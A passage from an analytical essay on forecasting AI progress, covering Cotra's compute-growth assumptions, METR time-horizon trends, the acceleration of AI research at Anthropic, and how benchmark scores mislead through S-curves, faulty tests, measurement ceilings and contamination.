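Correcting only her assumption about algorithmic progress removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, effective compute grew about 1.9 times as fast as she had assumed.

This arithmetic shows the size of the error but doesn't reproduce her date. Counting 21.6 years from 2020 gives about 2041, while her median fell in the 2050s, because the full model was more complicated than dividing by a constant growth rate. Her date is still unresolved because AGI has not arrived, so only the growth rate has been properly tested so far.

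Many critics instead attacked the anchors, which do look strange. But an error in an anchor changes the forecast much less than an error in the rate. If AGI needs ten times more computation than Cotra thought, the predicted date moves by only 1.8 years at her growth rate, and by about one year at the measured rate. Astral Codex Ten points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

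### Where the 30% came from

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They studied ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph. They retrained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the computation required halved about every 16 months.

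A 16-month halving time means that algorithms become about 68% more efficient each year. Cotra used 30% a year, which corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months. She chose a slower rate because image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear score, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody could do the same for an AGI, because nobody had built one. She also thought that an AGI might need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement.

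The paper's rate was already too slow for the purpose, and Cotra reduced it further. If she had used the 68% unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18.0 years instead of 21.6, so her adjustment accounts for 3.6 years of the error. The choice of source accounts for another 4.9.

Her reasons for the adjustment were sensible in 2020, but they led her in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten explains that, according to later research, the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the simple ways to match AlexNet with less compute, but they still had plenty left to find at the frontier of AI. Because the rate seems to depend so heavily on the task, the corrected figure of 200% a year also calls for caution. It is an estimate for the kinds of task that researchers have measured since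 2020, and it may not apply to whatever AI still has to learn.

Cotra had warned readers that, of her model's four main parts, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." The blogger nostalgebraist replied that she had spent her time on the wrong things, since a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that the model used single numbers for such quantities when it should have used ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as most forecasters now expect.

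Using a range of halving times would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because all the evidence Cotra had collected came from tasks on which progress was slower. She had also seen a summary of older research that put the halving time between 13 and 36 months. Repeating the calculation with those two figures gives 17 and 22 years, while the measured rate gives 13 years.

### Checking the correction

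Crox was reviewing a model by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's work in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. His best guess was that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. That would take about 7.2 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, or about 3.9 years if it grew 10.7-fold. These figures leave out any help from AI itself. Davidson included that help in his model, and his median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's.

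Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones. The recalculation puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, near the 10.7 above, but puts Davidson's original assumption at only about 2.5-fold. Correcting the growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from revising the share of AI research tasks that the models of 2024 could already do. The central estimate was 2.5%, with 1% and 10% as the slow and fast cases, and there was little hard evidence for any of them.

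The measured growth rate therefore holds up under the check, and it is still three to five times the rate either model assumed. But it explains only about half of the move to 2030, so a reader can accept the faster growth and still reasonably doubt the rest.

### Seven months or four

Cotra's report had too little data on algorithms. Forecasters who use METR's time horizons have a measured trend, but they must choose which part of it to extend. Before 2024, horizons grew about threefold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. Since then they have grown much faster. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart.

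At the start of 2026, the longest 50% time horizon on record was 4.8 hours. The formula for extending it is

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time)

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 16 hours | 52 hours |
| Four months | 39 hours | 308 hours |

Two forecasters could start from the same point on the same chart and differ more than twofold after a year and almost sixfold after two, with no way to tell from the formula who is right.

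Growth rates measured over a long period are less sensitive to noise. Suppose horizons really double every four months, so they grow eightfold in a year. If the last measurement is double the true value, they seem to have grown sixteenfold, and the doubling time looks like three months. If it is half the true value, the doubling time looks like six months. Over six years, the same errors would give a doubling time between 3.8 and 4.2 months. METR's individual measurements are often uncertain by about a factor of two, so a trend drawn through the latest two or three models is unreliable.

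A long window gives a steadier trend, but it averages over conditions that may have ended. Models from 2019 answered immediately and had not been trained to reason step by step. If training has changed permanently, including those models makes the estimated rate of progress too low.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. Her forecast implies a doubling about every five months, which is between the two doubling times in the table. She chose a middle course because she wasn't sure whether the faster recent pace was real, and because she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in her forecasts for 2025.

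Cotra withdrew the forecast on March 5, after seven weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. One doubling in the remaining ten months would have been enough to reach 24. Because that estimate was so uncertain, Cotra also looked at the tasks themselves. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

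Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, which would require doubling about every 3.3 months from 12 hours in February. One of her arguments was that long tasks may not get harder in the way short ones do. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a month-long project usually breaks down into smaller jobs. An AI that reliably handles 80-hour jobs might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and its measured horizon would then rise faster than any past trend. She expected this to work only partly, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project.

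The revised guess may be no better than the original. If the working week that Faisal reported in November means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the January median was too low by about three-quarters of a doubling, and the March guess was too high by about one and a third doublings. Other ways of converting a working week into a 50% horizon give much longer horizons, which would favor the March guess. In either case, a forecaster who reacts strongly to one surprising model risks overcorrecting.

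### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The faster pace since 2024 could be speeding up further, since AI companies now use AI to build better AI. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

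The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

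METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing in the coming year. The reasons for these judgments are mostly secret because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can check the index, but they have to trust METR about the cause of the acceleration.

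Some well-informed people had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's August report may also have understated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

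### What a doubled pace implies

If AI progress has doubled in speed, AI must be making researchers more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to work backward from the overall pace of progress.

1. Effective compute grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because part of the speed-up may have other causes. Epoch AI's growth rates give about 3.2.
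2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power stays on its old path, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up. This gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which fits. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the second step depends on an assumption, which nobody has tested well, about how much researchers' work matters relative to experiments. If the weights are 70% for researchers' work and 30% for experiments, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes only 4.8 times as much work, rather than nine.

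The forecast depends even more on whether the acceleration continues. The table shows how many years the next three years' progress would take at the old pace.

| Assumption | Old-pace years of progress after three years |
|---|---|
| Progress returns to the old pace | 3 |
| The pace stays at 1.4 times the old one | 4.2 |
| The pace stays at twice the old one | 6 |
| The pace is 2, then 4, then 8 times the old one | 14 |

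Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. She is right to call it naive, because METR has measured only one change of pace, with a wide margin of error. Estimating how fast the pace itself is changing takes at least one more measurement, and preferably several.

### Mistaking a burst for a trend

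Extrapolating from the fastest recent period of progress is a mistake if that progress came from a gain that companies can make only once. Forecasters who have underestimated the rate of progress several times will be tempted to do this.

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate to explain why time horizons began to grow faster. From 2024, developers trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and according to Astral Codex Ten, this is when the growth sped up. Letting a model reason ten times longer improves its answers right away. But each further tenfold increase costs ten times as much per answer, so developers can't keep lengthening the reasoning as fast as they did in the first few years. If longer reasoning explained the whole speedup, time horizons should eventually return to their old rate of growth, from a higher starting point.

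*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason. It puts recent growth at tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024. Developers had used very little of their computing power for this training, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total. To illustrate with invented numbers, if total computing power grows fourfold in a year and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%, the computing power for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. Another such year would raise the share to 100%, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total. The article therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

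The slowdown has not shown up yet. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal reported in November 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of that month's update that capabilities "are improving rapidly." The prediction still has a year to run. The one-off gain may also have already faded while another cause took over. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but by October 2026 it credited AI with most of it.

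A single strong model can also look like a change of pace. By Anthropic's measurements, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of schedule. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above the line. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued as before. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a single jump, because their scores kept rising at the faster rate. The distinction matters for forecasts because, after three years, a single jump would still put models only five months ahead of the old trend, while a doubled pace would put them three years ahead.

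The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rates of its parts don't. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate moved toward Anthropic's as its share increased. Extending the rise from 3.2 to 4.7 to 8 would give growth rates that neither company had ever sustained.

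In each of these cases, the useful evidence is about what drove the fast stretch and how much longer it can keep growing. A forecaster who can't tell should give some probability to both rates, then find out which rates would change her answer. In the earlier example, 60% of the company accounts need corrections today, and that share falls to a third of its previous level with every tenfold increase in effective compute. To get below 10% within two years, effective compute must grow at least 6.5-fold a year. Cotra's 2020 assumption is well below that rate and the measured 10.7-fold is well above it, so the forecaster needs only the probability that growth will stay above 6.5-fold a year until the end of 2028, rather than an exact rate.

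## Misreading benchmark scores

The forecaster assumed that each tenfold increase in effective compute would cut the share of company accounts needing corrections by two-thirds. Benchmark scores seldom follow such a simple rule. They tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the same improvement can add three points to one score and 23 to another. People who forget this read too much into a very low score, or into one that has almost stopped rising.

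### S-curves and log-odds

A typical benchmark has a few very easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. If models improve steadily, the best score rises slowly while they solve the easy tasks, quickly while they solve the medium ones and slowly again when only the hard ones are left, forming an S-curve over time.

The log-odds transformation straightens this curve. If *p* is the score written as a fraction,

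log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. If the S-curve is logistic, steady progress adds the same number of log-odds units every year but a varying number of percentage points.

| Log-odds | Score | Points gained since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
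| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |

METR uses the same curve to estimate time horizons. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the log-odds that a model completes a task equal β(ln h − ln t), where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *t* is the time a human needs for the task. If β is 0.86, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds. So if the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length follows an S-curve over time.

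Two results from AI Digest's 2025 survey illustrate the log-odds transformation. The best score on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks, rose from 35% to 82%, which raised its log-odds by about 2.1, from −0.62 to 1.52. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, rose from 71.7% to 80.9%, which raised its log-odds by about 0.5, from 0.93 to 1.44. The Cybench score rose about five times as much as the SWE-bench score in percentage points and about four times as much in log-odds, so the shape of the curve explains only a little of the difference.

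The median respondent expected scores to rise 27 points to 62% on Cybench and 16 points to 88% on SWE-bench Verified. In log-odds, these predicted gains were almost the same, 1.11 and 1.06. On that scale, progress was about twice as fast as predicted on Cybench and half as fast on SWE-bench Verified.

Log-odds are a better measure, but they still give misleading results if a benchmark's tasks cluster at a few levels of difficulty or if the answer key is wrong for some tasks.

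### Low scores on tests that look hard

At the bottom of the S-curve, a model can improve a great deal before its score rises much. A forecaster who sees a model score 7% on a difficult test may conclude that the test will stay difficult for years.

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict four benchmark scores. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. According to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), the best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. In log-odds, they had expected a gain of about 0.7, and the actual gain was 2.6. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered both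 results very unlikely. But progress was slower than they predicted on a test of image recognition on deliberately altered images.

These forecasters were bolder than many specialists. They had predicted a score of just over 50% on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score higher in 2026 than it actually did in 2022.

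The contest had flaws that made the miss look worse. Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions, and the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the same forecast would have looked much better. But Samotsvety's forecast was also too low, even though its software had no such limit.

A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, models went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster with a list of such histories would have had reason to give high MATH scores more than a tiny probability, even without knowing how anyone would achieve them.

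Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the following year and did well. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more mathematical training text, and estimated how much each would add, but he left out an important one, the extra general training data that larger models usually get. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MMLU again. At one point their median was 72.5%, although by Steinhardt's estimate combining two published methods would already have reached 74.2%.

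The survey respondents who underestimated Cybench scores made a similar mistake. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and concluded that many had focused on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. This misjudgment about publicity also lowered the forecasts. By the spring of 2026, according to AI World, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved about 100% of the tasks when given 30 tries at each, and Claude Mythos Preview had solved all of them on the first try.

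Respondents who forecast low scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, argued that language models were poor at interpreting what is on a screen. They were right about this weakness, but models could do much of the test without using the graphical interface.

### Expectations for FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems, an even lower starting score than on MATH. Scientific American took this to show that those models couldn't reason. But in a discussion among users of the proof-checking software Lean (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2024), one participant called even 2% "very impressive" and compared a very high score to beating the best human Go players. Neither remark included a date, so nobody can score either as a forecast.

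The mathematicians Epoch AI interviewed around that time gave dates for AI doing research, but not for the benchmark. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years. OpenAI's October 2026 results came about two years later, so Tao had underestimated AI's progress. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. He distrusted claims that machines would stop improving, because strong chess players had once told him the same about chess computers. He also said AI was "pretty close" to translating much of human mathematics into a form that computers can check, which was a good prediction.

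Scores rose much faster than readers of the first results would have guessed. The best score reached about 41% by the end of 2025. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 still solved less than 10% of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. By summer, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's new model scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model it is named after scored 97.6% on Tier 4.

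Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed seven. But even if no model could have scored on those 19, a model that solved 10% of the original 50 would have solved only 16% of the other 31. Most of the rise to 88% must therefore have come from better models.

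People also overreacted to good news about FrontierMath. In December 2024, about six weeks after the benchmark's release, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. The Epoch AI researcher who analyzed the survey then expected the best score to clearly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so a model that could handle graduate work might solve all of those. He later decided that he had read too much into o3, and that the difficulty levels didn't cleanly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't. For example, models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

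The 25% was also hard to reproduce. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had announced two scores each for o3 and the smaller o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's test of o3-mini gave 11%, and the commenter knew of no public way to get the higher score. The difference between 10% and 25% is 1.1 log-odds units, which is more than the best score rose in all of 2025. A forecaster who compares scores from different testers can therefore mistake a change of settings for a year of progress.

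### Guessing where the ceiling is

Near the top of the S-curve, scores rise slowly even when models are improving as fast as before. The curve also flattens when the remaining tasks are faulty, and readers can't tell either cause from a real slowdown by looking only at a chart of scores.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have stalled by early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. Many tests rejected correct repairs. One required a function called "get_annotation," a name that wasn't in the instructions. Other tests checked for features that the instructions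 didn't mention.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a reader could reasonably have put the ceiling near 84%. Six weeks later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% in February for its previous model, Opus 4.6. That increase of 1.3 log-odds units in two months was more than twice the gain in all of 2025. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* had held back an analysis of the benchmark because it seemed clear that scores would level off well below 100%, and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible.

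Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or memorized it during training. Either way, a stronger model could pass many of the problems OpenAI had described as "extremely difficult or impossible." Someone who had taken the flat scores as a sign that AI had stopped improving at programming would have been wrong within weeks.

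The survey respondents made the opposite mistake about the same benchmark when they forecast a score of 88% for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, they argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that AI companies trained hard for this particular test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Many therefore chose a figure close to 90%, where they expected saturation.

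But the curve is steepest halfway to the ceiling, and a score of 71.7% was already well past that point. For a ceiling *c* below 100%, the transformation is ln(p / (c − p)). With a ceiling of 90%, going from 71.7% to 88% requires a gain of 2.4 units, more than Cybench gained in its exceptional year. A forecaster who believed in a 90% ceiling should have predicted a score clearly below it. Epoch AI was puzzled that the score had stopped at 81%, because the arguments were broadly right and models had together solved 87% of the problems. The shortfall may have been partly chance.

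Early scores give almost no information about the level at which scores will plateau. Suppose models score 5% and then 10% on an accounting test in successive years. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 60% predicts 18% for the third year, and one with a ceiling of 95% predicts 19%. The ceilings are 35 points apart, but the third year's score will hardly help to choose between them. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, which is that tiny changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

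In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, most of them probably real. If models couldn't score on those problems, the original version had an unrecognized maximum score of about 67%, and a forecast of 75% for 2025, which once looked reasonable, could not have come true however good the models were.

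Some forecasters overlooked maximum scores even when these were public. RE-Bench, the machine learning test in AI Digest's survey, has seven problems whose maximum scores average 1.82. The questionnaire gave the figures needed to calculate this, but some respondents predicted a higher average, apparently without checking.

### Trusting a measure past its range

A test can also become too easy to measure the best models. METR's tasks reached that point with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

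A simplified example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten tasks of ten hours each, and β is 0.86. A model that solves five of them has a horizon of 10 hours. Solving seven implies 27 hours, and solving nine implies 129, almost five times as long. If a model solved all ten, the estimate would have no upper limit. The upper end of the interval is therefore much further from the estimate than the lower end.

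METR's suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra adds in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the times humans need for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured. METR calculated how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on reasonable choices in the analysis.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours |
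| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, corrected for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The oddest result is in the second row, where giving the model a better record on easy tasks lowers its horizon by a quarter. This happens because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so a few failures on very easy ones make the curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there is little data to constrain it. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of public machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

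All these figures are within the published interval, but the lowest is less than half the estimate that most people saw. According to Understanding AI, the 12-hour data point did much to create the impression that AI progress was accelerating. That impression may have been correct, since later evidence supported it, but the one data point was too uncertain to establish it.

It is also a mistake to treat the top of the interval as a real possibility just because the calculation allows it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval reaching past 20 hours. Its announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks, not to the model's ability. The measurement is still useful despite the wide interval. In a reply to a critic in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark),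 METR*, someone from METR argued that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model. Differences between models are therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 is now in the same position. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of its 41 private problems. Solving 39 gives log-odds of 3.0, solving 40 gives 3.7, and solving all 41 would give infinity. One problem now changes the log-odds as much as many months of progress did at lower scores.

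### Predicting scores from computing power and other tests

Some researchers calculate a future score from other measurements instead of judging how hard a test looks. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) combined benchmark results into one ability score per model and compared these scores with METR's time horizons. Among 14 reasoning models, the ability score accounted for about 98% of the variation in time horizons. On April 7, before METR had tested Mythos Preview, Donahue predicted that its 50% time horizon would be 16 hours.

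The commenter who had doubted that 93.9% was possible converted that score into a horizon of 34.4 hours. METR couldn't say which estimate was closer, because its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The commenter's method gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 6 hours, half of METR's figure. Scores on different tests clearly rise together, but an estimate of one from another can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

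Formal methods can produce the same error as a crowd. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) projected models' general ability from their release dates and then converted it into benchmark scores. It predicted that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The survey's forecast was 88%, and both were too high by about the same amount.

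Computing power predicts a model's average score across many tasks better than its scores on individual tasks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) tested forecasts for models trained with ten times more computing power than those used to fit the trend. The forecasts were typically off by about 6 percentage points for the combined score on a collection of hard tasks, but by about 18 points for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

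Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. With partial credit, performance often improved smoothly as models grew.

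Suppose a set of company accounts has 20 entries and counts as correct only if all 20 are right. If a model gets each entry right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 1% of its accounts will be correct. That share rises to 12% if it gets each entry right 90% of the time, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. A forecaster who sees only the 1% will think the task is far beyond AI, but checking single entries would show that it is much closer.

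The jump still matters under Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because a company needs the whole set to be right. The argument also helps forecasters only if they have a finer measure before the jump. Some jumps have another cause. Scores on MATH rose from 7% to 50% with Minerva, a Google model given extra training on a large amount of mathematical text. A forecaster who had only extended the trend in computing power would have missed that rise.

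### Contamination and training to the test

Skeptics can reasonably discount rising scores because a model may have been trained on the answers. OpenAI found strong evidence of this in SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from public software projects. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the instructions didn't require but that it had learned about from the software's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, and stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

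If memorization explained most of the jump to 93.9%, Mythos Preview should have gained much less on versions of the test with less leakage. OpenAI found contamination much rarer and milder in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix. The scores below come from *SWE-bench*, a page summarizing Anthropic's results, and the commenter's comparison.

| Version of the test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
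|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.3 |
| Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.1 |
| Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 0.7 |
| Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 1.4 |

The gain on Pro is nearly as large as the gain on Verified, so memory probably explains only a small part of the increase, though it could still explain much of the score itself.

Tests built from new material make this easier to judge. ExploitBench measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version but only 39% on one that OpenAI built from flaws from the previous three months. The new version may also be harder, but a skeptic would be right to distrust the 100%. An optimist could answer that OpenAI's previous model scored 5.5% on the new version, so GPT-6 Astra did much better on problems that neither model is likely to have seen.

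FrontierMath raised a different suspicion, that OpenAI's models benefited from the company's access to the problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. If access made no difference, we would expect about three of the eight to be in that group. The numbers are small, but they show no sign of an advantage from access. Anthropic had no such access, and its Fable 5 later solved most of Tier 4.

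A model can't have memorized the answer to an unsolved problem. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced 14 unsolved problems, the leading models showed little promise and sometimes stopped after identifying a problem as open. Epoch AI still thought AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. The mathematical results of 2026 proved it right, and skeptics can't attribute them to leaked solutions.

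A forecaster predicting the score on a popular benchmark should expect training to the test to raise it, but one predicting what AI can do should discount the part of the gain that won't carry over to new tasks. The forecaster with the question about company accounts could estimate that part by giving each new model two sets of accounts, one from a published accounting test and one that companies completed after the model's training ended. If only the first score rises from one model to the next, the gain came from training to the test.

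## From test results to dependable work

Suppose a new model does as well on the recently completed accounts as on the published test. The forecaster can then be fairly sure that it has learned some accounting, but she still doesn't know whether a company could rely on it without an accountant. Optimists most often go wrong here, by taking a demonstration or a test score as a sign that AI will soon do the whole job.

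A job includes things that a test usually leaves out. If an AI does the accounts for a small business, its work has to be reliable, because the owner will send the accounts to the tax office. The goal may be unclear, for example if she hasn't decided whether a new van belongs to the business or to her family. Someone may have to count the stock in a warehouse, and a bank may accept the accounts only with a qualified accountant's signature. Someone also has to check and correct the work, which can cost more than the AI saves. Developers may overcome all these obstacles, but a forecast that assumes an AI can do the job as soon as it scores well on the test leaves out the time that would take.

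### Small errors over many steps

Reliability is the easiest of these to calculate. As in the example of accounts with 20 entries, a system that succeeds on 95% of steps completes only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of jobs with 20 independent steps. To get nine jobs in ten right, the standard in the forecaster's question, it would need to succeed on about 99.5% of steps, which means making about a tenth as many errors.

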